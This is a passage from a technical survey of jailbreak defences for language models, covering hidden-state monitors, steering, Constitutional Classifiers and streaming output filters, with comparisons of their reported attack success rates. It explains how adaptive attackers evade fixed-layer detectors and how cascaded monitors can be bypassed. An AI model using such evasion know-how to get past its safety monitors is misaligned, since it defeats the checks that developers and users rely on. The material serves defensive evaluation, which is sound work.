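Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard only the prompts, whereas TrajGuard also had access to the answer. This makes a large difference for cipher attacks. Llama Guard 3 stopped none of them, probably because the prompt looks like gibberish until the model decodes it. The comparison supports checking the answer, but it doesn't show that hidden states are better evidence than the words.

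A fair test would run the same filters on the unfinished answer every few tokens and tune every safeguard to the same false positive rate. It should also include other detectors that monitor hidden states during the answer, such as SafeNudge's small classifier.

The most informative comparison would be between TrajGuard and its own judge working alone. Liu and colleagues ran the judge every 40 tokens without the monitor, but they reported only false positives, which were no higher than with the monitor, and delay, which rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per answer. If the judge alone stops as many attacks, the hidden-state monitor saves time but adds no protection.

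### Steering: adding a direction to the hidden state

Instead of stopping the answer, software can change the hidden states from which the model chooses its words. The usual method, called steering, adds a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers:

```
new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction
```

The value of α sets the strength of the change. To find a direction, *Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) collected hidden states from harmless and harmful prompts, without using any jailbreaks. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. That direction is useful only if harm is the main difference between the prompts. If the harmful prompts were also much longer, the direction might mostly reflect length.

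In the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak prompts lay between the harmless and harmful groups. Jailbreak Antidote steers them back towards the harmful side to restore the refusal, because a safety-trained model refuses prompts that it represents as harmful. This kind of steering therefore probably does little for a model that was never trained to refuse. TrajGuard instead treats closeness to the harmful region as a warning.

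Shen and colleagues found that most of the direction's numbers were close to zero, so they kept only the largest ones. Suppose a hidden state has four numbers and the method keeps two:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hidden state | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Full direction | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Direction after removing small values | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| New hidden state at α = 2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 3.0 |

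*Jailbreak Antidote* reports that changing about 5% of the numbers works as well as changing all of them. An operator can also adjust α at any time without retraining the model, for example to make a service for children more cautious. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Its tests covered nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, ten attacks and six other safeguards.

Because α is fixed, Jailbreak Antidote changes the model's internal states as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. In the TERM paper's later tests, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's defence success rate from 38.1% to 76.6% but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 5.6% to 8.6%. On Gemma-2-9B, defence success rose only from 30.3% to 41.6%.

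### TERM: changing what a layer contributes

*TERM* proposes a correction that varies from token to token and uses no fixed direction. Its signal comes from the model's attention weights. TERM measures how evenly these weights are spread:

```
H = −(sum of w × log w over the earlier tokens) / log(number of earlier tokens)
```

H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. With four earlier tokens, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an H of about 0.12.

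TERM works at a single layer, the 12th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B:

1. The software measures H over the end of the prompt, which gives a baseline for that particular request.
2. At each step of the answer, it measures H over the most recent tokens and subtracts the baseline and a small margin. A positive result means that attention has become more spread out than it was in the prompt.
3. It divides the result by the typical size of recent results and converts it to an activation, η, between 0 and 1.
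4. It accumulates the activations in a control value, C, which is half the previous C plus half of η.
5. It multiplies the layer's contribution to the hidden state at the last few tokens by ω, which is 1 − 9C but never less than −1.

When ω is 1, the layer works normally. At 0 it contributes nothing, and at −1 the software subtracts what the layer would have added. Here is an invented case in which the activation is high at only one token:

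| Token | η | C | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.72 |

At these settings, the reference values for Llama-3.1-8B, one strong activation is enough to completely reverse the layer's contribution. Accumulation therefore mainly prolongs the correction rather than delaying it until evidence builds up. According to the paper's appendix, smoothing doesn't guarantee a weak first response.

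The reversal provides nearly all of the protection. When the developers stopped ω from going below zero, Llama-3.1-8B's defence success rate fell from 97.0% to 41.7%, barely above the 38.1% without a safeguard. The baseline keeps TERM from interfering with harmless requests. Without it, TERM still blocked 93.7% of attacks, but the model failed to properly answer 77.8% of harmless requests.

It isn't obvious why more evenly spread attention should indicate harm. The main evidence in *TERM* is that H almost perfectly separates harmful requests from school mathematics problems in the best layers. But those two kinds of text differ in many other ways, so H may be detecting something other than harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) illustrates this problem with a probe that reads hidden states in an early layer. The probe's ROC-AUC was only 0.643 for telling harmful prompts from harmless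 ones, but 0.866 for telling apart two collections of harmless text. *TERM* itself describes C as a control signal, not a measure of harm.

### TERM's results

The main tests used seven attacks and two sets of harmless questions that sound unsafe, XSTest and OKTest, with GPT-4o as the judge. In each cell below, the first figure is the defence success rate and the second is the share of harmless questions that the model failed to answer. AdaSteer steers along fixed directions but chooses the strength for each prompt:

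| Safeguard | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% / 5.6% | 41.4% / 5.0% | 30.3% / 13.7% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6% / 8.6% | 69.6% / 6.8% | 41.6% / 16.7% |
| CAST | 63.4% / 5.0% | 42.0% / 4.4% | 34.1% / 18.1% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 2.1% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 85.9% / 7.2% |
| TERM | 97.0% / 1.4% | 98.4% / 0.6% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

TERM blocked the most attacks and left fewer harmless questions unanswered than the unprotected models did. But AdaSteer, which uses fixed directions, came within 3 to 7 points of TERM's defence success, so the TERM developers' argument against fixed directions is weaker than their results suggest. They argue that one direction may not suit all jailbreaks because different jailbreaks occupy different regions of the hidden states. Adapting the strength to each prompt may matter more than avoiding a fixed direction.

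These figures can't be compared with TrajGuard's 95% because the attacks' success rates differed between the tests even without a safeguard. On unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, the cipher attack succeeded 20% of the time in Liu and colleagues' tests and 100% of the time in TERM's. For GCG, the rates were 96% and 40%, respectively.

TERM also helped much less on some other models. Defence success rose from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, it rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, but the share of harmless questions left unanswered also rose, from 2.9% to 7.4%. Of the 650 attack prompts compared individually on that model, 15.9% succeeded only without TERM and 8.6% succeeded only with it.

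Performance on ordinary tasks fell modestly. The score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 86.9% to 84.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 91.1% to 87.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, and hardly changed on Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B generated text at 94.3% of its normal speed.

The choice of layer matters far more. When TERM acted at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed to answer over 96% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 1.2% at the 12th layer. The developers used XSTest for both this comparison and the main results, so the main results may somewhat overstate TERM's performance.

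### Attackers who know the detector

If a detector always reads the same layer or measures movement along the same direction, an attacker who knows this can look for a prompt that makes the model comply while the monitored numbers still look normal. The model may also represent the harm in layers that the detector doesn't read.

Several studies from 2026 found that this is a serious problem for detectors that read the prompt. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four such detectors with full knowledge of how they worked. The detectors caught at most 28% of the attack prompts on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe in a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 from an adaptive attack. Making a detector stricter isn't an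 easy remedy, because one of the four that Zhang and colleagues tested already flagged 32% of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

The usual response is to monitor more of the model. Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, records how the prompt ranks among known harmless and harmful examples at every layer. It caught 76% of adaptive attack prompts on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B. Attackers can't optimise directly against a ranking, so the researchers had to attack an approximation of it, and attacks on a better approximation might succeed more often. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) similarly breaks a detector that uses one layer and rebuilds it to use several layers and token positions.

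None of these studies tested TrajGuard or TERM. TrajGuard monitors eight layers throughout the answer, which should make evasion harder because the model's internal states have to look harmless while the text gives usable instructions. But the layers and reference regions are fixed, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could in theory evade them. TERM has no fixed direction for an attacker to avoid, but it relies on one signal from one layer, and its developers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

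Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the safeguard off. The objection therefore matters most for companies that build services on open models, because an attacker can study the same model at home. TrajGuard is particularly vulnerable because its judge checks an answer only after the monitor raises an alarm, so an attacker who evades the monitor avoids the judge too. An operator could reduce the risk by also running the judge at random points in some answers, though this would cause more pauses.

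## Constitutional Classifiers and other filters that stop an answer as it is written

Anthropic runs filters called Constitutional Classifiers alongside its Claude models. The filters are separate language models trained to recognise dangerous content, and they can stop an answer while Claude is still writing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers* to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike most of the safeguards covered so far, these filters have been tested against paid human attackers and used with real users.

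The main target of Constitutional Classifiers was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a subject. Building a weapon takes many steps, so a person without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

### From written rules to two classifiers

The constitution is a list of rules in plain language that describe permitted and restricted content. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into classifiers in three steps:

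1. A model with no training to refuse wrote requests for every category in the constitution, both harmful and harmless, and answered them.
2. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks.
3. The researchers trained two language models on the results, along with a pool of ordinary harmless text.

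If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data.

The first classifier reads the prompt before Claude answers. The second reads only the answer, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. Because the second classifier doesn't see the prompt, the first also learned to block prompts that ask for an encoded answer.

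In training, each partial answer gets the label of the complete answer, as in FUDGE. As training proceeds, the score used at each token gradually shifts from the classifier's score at that token to its highest score so far in the answer. This matches real use, where one high score ends the answer and a later low score can't restore it.

### Tests with paid attackers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten weapons questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. A judge model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much relevant detail.

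None of the 113 reports reached this standard on all ten questions. When success required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best attacker got the model to answer six questions, counting all of their reports together. Many of the highest-scoring reports scored well because of how answers were judged. For instance, very long answers happened to mention enough of the expected details.

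In one report, the classifier had flagged the answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through each time, so the report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated what these results could mean for a real attacker by assuming a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a task would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that this treats the steps as independent and equally difficult.

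However, the prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test therefore doesn't show that a filter lenient enough for ordinary users can resist the same attackers.

### The first practical version

The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with attack methods left out of the training data, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

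The 0.38-point increase applies only to the narrow version. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Chemistry questions caused more false alarms than general conversation.

Much of the protection may come from the prompt classifier, which acts before the answer begins. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the attackers' prompts and found that 14% succeeded against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the few attacks that got past the prompt classifier. The 14% rate is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

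### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Heat it gently for an hour" is harmless advice about soup, but a classifier that sees only the answer may not be able to tell what "it" is. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this, and replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks each new batch of the answer in that context.

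In new tests with paid attackers, a jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Attackers found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the older design's, but the counts are small. If the designs were equally robust and every attempt had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time.

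The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model processed the answers as well as the prompts.

### Cheap checks first

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to reduce the compute needed. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The first stage can't trigger a refusal by itself, so it can have a low threshold without causing many false refusals.

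In the researchers' first cascade, the small model used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the large model uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of that. Reducing the large model's compute would therefore have saved little, so the researchers looked for a first stage that needed less.

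They chose a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in Claude's hidden states by learned weights and adds up the results. For Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 1/20,000 of the 8 billion or so that a separate model with 4 billion parameters would need.

Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token has the label of its complete answer, the paragraph counts as harmful in one case and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a harm probability of 0.5 for text that is entirely harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a different weight in the training error:

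```
weight of token t  ∝  exp(z_t / τ)
```

Here z_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, which is positive when the text seems harmful and negative when it seems harmless. The constant τ was 1. Suppose, for example, that the score is −4 in the opening paragraph and 3 in the instructions. A token in the instructions then has about 1,100 times (exp(7)) the weight of a token in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, the same rule heavily penalises any sudden high score, because such a score could stop the answer in real use.

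If the probe's score passes its threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The software then combines the two scores:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. If the refusal threshold were 0, the answer would continue despite the probe's positive score, which indicates suspicion. Combining the scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different errors.

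In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so there were about 110 escalations for every refusal. The table compares the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
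|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then large model | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in how much compute the filters need. If the older pair added about 24% to the compute used to run the model, as it did in 2025, the newest design would add less than 1%.

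The refusal rate fell less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but that figure came from a different filter with different thresholds. In the newer comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. Adding the probe increased refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. No jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the usual detail. One vulnerability is too few to show that the final design is stronger than the earlier ones, especially since the protected model and some of the questions changed between tests. The cascade also has the same weakness as TrajGuard, because an attack that gets past the first detector never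 reaches the second.

### What users of current models see

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, lists six commercial models that now have filters of this kind, including Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When a filter fires, the developer's program receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. The refusal may come before any text or partway through the answer. If it comes partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text. A refusal by the model itself is marked the same way, but Anthropic says the category shows which classifier blocked a request.

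Developers can also route a refused request to another model. If the filter stops an answer that is already streaming to the user, the second model continues from the text already written. This resembles a forced opening, so the second model's safeguards matter.

In the Claude apps, what happens depends on the subject and the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes these outcomes:

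| Type of request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | Switch to Opus 4.8 | Switch to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both harmless and dangerous uses | No switch | Switch to Opus 5 |
| Certain work on developing advanced language models | No switch | Switch to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

After a switch, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays with the less capable model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message or send it to another model. The filters also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

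Switching models, like SafeNudge's redirection, still gives the user an answer, but the user knows that something has changed. However, Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 was to limit the model's help with some AI development requests without telling users (Willison, 2026). Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and said it would make the safeguard visible.

OpenAI also combines model refusals with classifiers that monitor the system, and it looks for misuse afterwards. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal states to detect when the model is helping with a cyberattack.

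Expert testers have bypassed the probe-free cascade from Cunningham and colleagues, and people have also bypassed the filters on the deployed Fable 5. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier.

### How often deployed filters interrupt harmless requests

Public figures on false alarms are hard to compare. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involve a switch to another model, while 0.05% of queries were refused in the Sonnet 4.5 trial. The first figure counts sessions, each of which can contain many queries. Both figures include correct interventions as well as false alarms, although false alarms can still make up a large share of refusals when real attacks are rare.

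Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology questions because Anthropic judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later relaxed this filter. The company rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and describe them in detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions caused about 85% fewer switches after the update. The filter still interrupts professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology.

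Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output only in the categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, the development of competing models and attempts to extract reasoning. Cybersecurity wasn't among them, which suggests that false positives are more common there.

The cybersecurity filter seems to catch undisguised requests reliably. According to SC Media, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive cybersecurity task when testers did not try to evade them. An automated attacker with 400 turns that could go back and retry after each block succeeded 5.4% of the time.

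### Stopping too early or too late

A filter that acts early has little context. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of an answer about preventing drug overdoses, which a filter might stop at the word "overdose". Waiting for more text would show that this answer is harmless, but it would also let users read more of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

Li and colleagues measured part of this problem with ModernBERT, a text classifier they had trained on complete answers. It wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless answers when it checked them after they were complete, and about 9% when it checked them as they were written. It caught about 96% of harmful answers either way. As with SafeNudge's detectors, repeated checks and training on complete answers probably both contributed to the extra false alarms.

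An invented example shows how delay and exposure depend on when the software checks the answer. A model writes 50 tokens per second, and its answer has 20 sentences of 25 tokens each. The first 100 tokens are harmless and the other 400 are harmful. A detector that checks every token needs 15 harmful tokens before it fires. Checking a sentence takes 0.1 seconds, and checking the whole answer takes 0.3 seconds.

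| Method | First text appears after | Harmful tokens the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every token and show text immediately | 0.02 seconds | 15 |
| Check each sentence before showing it | 0.6 seconds | 0 |
| Check the complete answer before showing it | 10.3 seconds | 0 |
| Show the answer live and check it at the end | 0.02 seconds | 400 |

With sentence checking, the user waits 0.5 seconds for the model to write the first sentence and 0.1 seconds for the detector to check it. The model writes the next sentence during the check, so the delay stays at 0.6 seconds. The detector blocks all the harmful text only if it recognises the first harmful sentence. If it needs two sentences to recognise the harm, the user sees the first one, which is 25 tokens long.

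If the software held back the latest 15 tokens, a delay of 0.3 seconds, checking every token would also keep the user from seeing any harmful text in this case. An answer that becomes harmful gradually may need a longer delay.

FreoStream, built by Wang and colleagues, uses a fast detector to flag tokens as an answer is written. When it flags one, a second process predicts how the answer will continue and reasons about whether it is safe. The system stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. In tests with GPT-4o as the protected model, the second check reduced refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the attack success rate rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. However, the answer continues during the second check, so the user may see more harmful text before it stops.

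### Filters designed for unfinished answers

Four recent filters are designed to classify unfinished answers more accurately. They differ in what they are trained to predict and when they show the text to the user.

Li and colleagues trained the Streaming Content Monitor on labels for individual words. They collected about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and had a language model mark the harmful sentences. In those sentences, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not words such as "the" and "of". About a third of the words in harmful answers received the label.

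During training, the monitor also predicts whether the complete answer is harmful. An extra penalty discourages it from calling an answer harmful when it has found no harmful token:

```
penalty = −log(1 − h + h × m)
```

The score for the complete answer is h, and m is the highest score of any token. When h is 0.9, the penalty is about 1.66 if m is 0.1 and about 0.09 if m is 0.9. The penalty helps the monitor connect early words with how the answer turns out. In use, the monitor keeps only the part that scores tokens.

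The monitor reached a macro F1 score above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of each answer. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. In a 500-token answer, 18% is 90 tokens, which is enough for some useful instructions if users see the text as it is written. The test answers came from the same collection as the training data, so the monitor might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

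StreamGuard, described in *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), tries to act before the harmful part of an answer arrives. It is trained to predict the expected harm of the finished answer, which is much like the value in value-filtered decoding. For each unfinished answer in training, four models write four continuations each, a judge scores all 16 results for harm, and the average score becomes the target. If the judge gave 12 of them a score of 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. Because StreamGuard learns to predict this average directly, it doesn't have to write any continuations while protecting a model.

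An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it should get a high score because most continuations would be harmful. An opening such as "The" should get a low score, even if it came from an answer that later became harmful. Scoring openings by their likely continuations avoids the labelling problem that Cunningham and colleagues dealt with by weighting the tokens.

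On 813 harmful answers, the largest StreamGuard model stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is trained to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe, stopped 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's forecasts therefore brought a modest improvement without raising the false positive rate on harmless answers to XSTest questions, which was 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But an answer stopped at the end of the first harmful sentence still counts as stopped in time, so a user watching it live could read most of that sentence.

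Kavumba and colleagues also report an F1 score of 97.5 for StreamGuard on this test. All 813 answers were harmful, so the score reflects only how many of them StreamGuard caught, not how often it flags harmless answers by mistake. On six test sets with both harmful and harmless answers, its average F1 was 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

*SentGuard* uses the sentence-by-sentence approach from the invented example. A buffer holds each sentence until the filter has checked it together with the prompt and everything before it. The filter was trained on 62,000 complete and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where each harmful answer became unsafe. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. The false positive rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2% across the sets, so an operator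 would need to measure it on their own traffic. On BeaverTails, SentGuard caught 76.3% of unsafe answers at the first sentence and 83.5% by the second. The buffer can hide a harmful sentence only if the filter flags it before release, so some users would still see one or more.

*PGuard* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reads the protected model's hidden states, as the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ does. It adjusts the weight it gives each of several layers at every token, since signs of harm may appear in different layers at different points. The simplest version evaluates each token separately, while others keep a running summary of the answer so far. No version changes the model's text unless the operator acts on a warning.

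Reusing the hidden states keeps the delay small. On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total response time. Its average F1 score of 0.836 on text was close to that of Qwen3Guard, a separate filter. But that score comes from judging users' prompts, so it is weak evidence of how well PGuard detects harm in an unfinished answer. PGuard can also pass suspicious text to a larger filter for a second check.

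| Filter | What it checks | Main published results |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Text, at every token | Macro F1 above 0.95 after 18% of the answer |
| StreamGuard | Text, at every token | 92.6% of harmful answers stopped in time, 4.9% missed, 4.5% false positives |
| SentGuard | Text, at every sentence | 90.5% of harmful answers caught within two sentences, 7.41% false positives |
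| PGuard | Hidden states, at every token | F1 of 0.836 on prompts, 0.82% to 2.26% added time |

The filters can't be ranked by these figures, because the figures come from different tests and a filter's score can change a lot from one test to another. For example, Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9% of harmful answers in time in Kavumba and colleagues' test, but in SentGuard's tests it caught between 37% and 92% within two sentences, depending on the test set.

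The choice also depends on access to the model, as it did with SafeNudge's two detectors. The first three filters read only text and work with any model, while PGuard needs access to hidden states and must be trained separately for each model.

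## What the reported attack success rates measure and how far they can be compared

Almost every safeguard covered so far greatly reduced attack success in published tests. The table gives one main result for each of nine systems. For SafeProbing and TERM, attack success is one minus the published defence success rate.

| Safeguard | Signal | Action | Model | Attacks | Judge | Attack success | Cost to ordinary use |
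|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | A second model's probabilities | Reweights two tokens | Vicuna-7B | PAIR | Refusal phrases | 88% → 4% | MT-Bench 6.70 → 6.63 |
| Value-filtered decoding | Estimated chance of a safe ending | Bans risky tokens | Small open model | None, only undisguised requests | Llama-3.1-8B | 16% → 6.5% | Up to 45% of safe answers changed |
| SafeNudge | WildGuard's harm score | Inserts a sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | Forced openings | WildGuard | 78.8% → 41.5% | IFEval 60.8% → 55.8% |
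| SafeThink | Safety score of each reasoning step | Replaces unsafe steps | Several image-and-text models | Jailbreaks with images | GPT-4 | 44.0% → 5.3% | MathVista unchanged at 63.5% |
| SafeProbing | Probability of a warning | Ends the answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Seven jailbreaks | Llama Guard 3 | 69.0% → 4.9% | 48% more time |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Hidden state at a marker | Ends the answer | Gemma-2-9B | Four jailbreaks | None, any answer not refused counts | 76.5% → 2.0% | 0.4% of safe XSTest questions flagged |
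| TrajGuard | Movement of hidden states | Ends the answer | Vicuna-7B | 12 jailbreaks | GPT-4o, top harm score only | 75% → 5% | XSTest refusals up 1.5 points |
| TERM | Spread of attention | Changes one layer's contribution | Llama-3.1-8B | Seven jailbreaks | GPT-4o | 61.9% → 3.0% | GSM8K 86.9% → 84.2% |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Two classifiers' scores | Blocks the prompt or ends the answer | Claude | Machine-written jailbreaks | Automated | 86% → 4.4% | Refusals up 0.38 points, 23.7% more computing |

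Eight of the nine tests used open models, and seven had a language model judge the answers. None of these results comes from an attack designed around the safeguard. The tests otherwise have little in common, so ranking the systems by their final rates would be a mistake. For example, the headline rates are 4% for SafeDecoding and 4.9% for SafeProbing. When Zhao and colleagues ran both on Qwen2.5-7B with the same attacks and judge, attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against SafeDecoding and 4.9% against SafeProbing. Poor training of SafeDecoding's expert model may explain part of that gap.

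The papers' tests differ enough to produce different attack success rates on the same model without any safeguard. Attacks on unprotected Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 57% of the time in TrajGuard's tests, 61.9% in TERM's, 72.0% in Any-Depth Alignment's and 78.8% in SafeNudge's, a spread of 22 points.

### Percentage points and relative reductions

The same result can look large or modest depending on how the researchers express it. SafeNudge's main result is a fall from 78.8% to 41.5%:

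```
difference in percentage points = 78.8 − 41.5 = 37.3
relative reduction              = 37.3 / 78.8 = 47%
```

Value-filtered decoding lowered the attack success rate by 9.5 points, or 59%. SafeNudge's reduction was much larger in points but smaller in relative terms. The point reduction is the number of harmful answers the safeguard prevented per 100 attempts in that test. The relative reduction is the share of otherwise successful attempts it stopped, which accounts for different starting rates. But a safeguard that stops half of the easy attacks may stop none of the hard ones, so the relative reduction doesn't necessarily carry over to another test either.

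### The choice of requests and attacks

Averages over several attacks depend on which attacks the researchers include. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of tests that treats models as closed boxes, scores resistance to jailbreaks from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer models. GPT-4o scored 84.21 against a set of direct jailbreaks called Jailbroken, but only 5.00 against PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to the model. The overall score is the plain average of three tests. Giving PAIR half of the total weight would reverse the order of two models:

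| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Published average | Average with PAIR as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23.00 | 96.77 | 99.72 | 73.17 | 60.6 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.00 | 99.07 | 71.55 | 70.54 | 63.2 |

Neither weighting is correct in general. An attacker would choose the method that works best, so the lowest of the three scores is a better measure of security than either average.

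Success rates depend just as much on how researchers generate the attacks. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Both sets drew on the same publicly documented techniques and differed only in the skill used to combine them. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. On Grok 4.5, it found 63 universal jailbreaks by random search and 385 with expert guidance. If each was a separate attack, the success rates were 6.3% and 77%. The corresponding rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro were 1.8% and 46%.

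The choice of test requests can distort a rate too. Most of the requests in SafeNudge's test concerned non-violent crimes, so the average is a poor guide to results on requests about weapons. Developers may also have trained their models on public test sets, deliberately or not. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, uses private test items for this reason, so outsiders can't check or repeat the tests.

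### The number of attempts

Many published rates describe a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

```
chance of at least one success in 20 attempts = 1 − 0.95^20 = 64%
```

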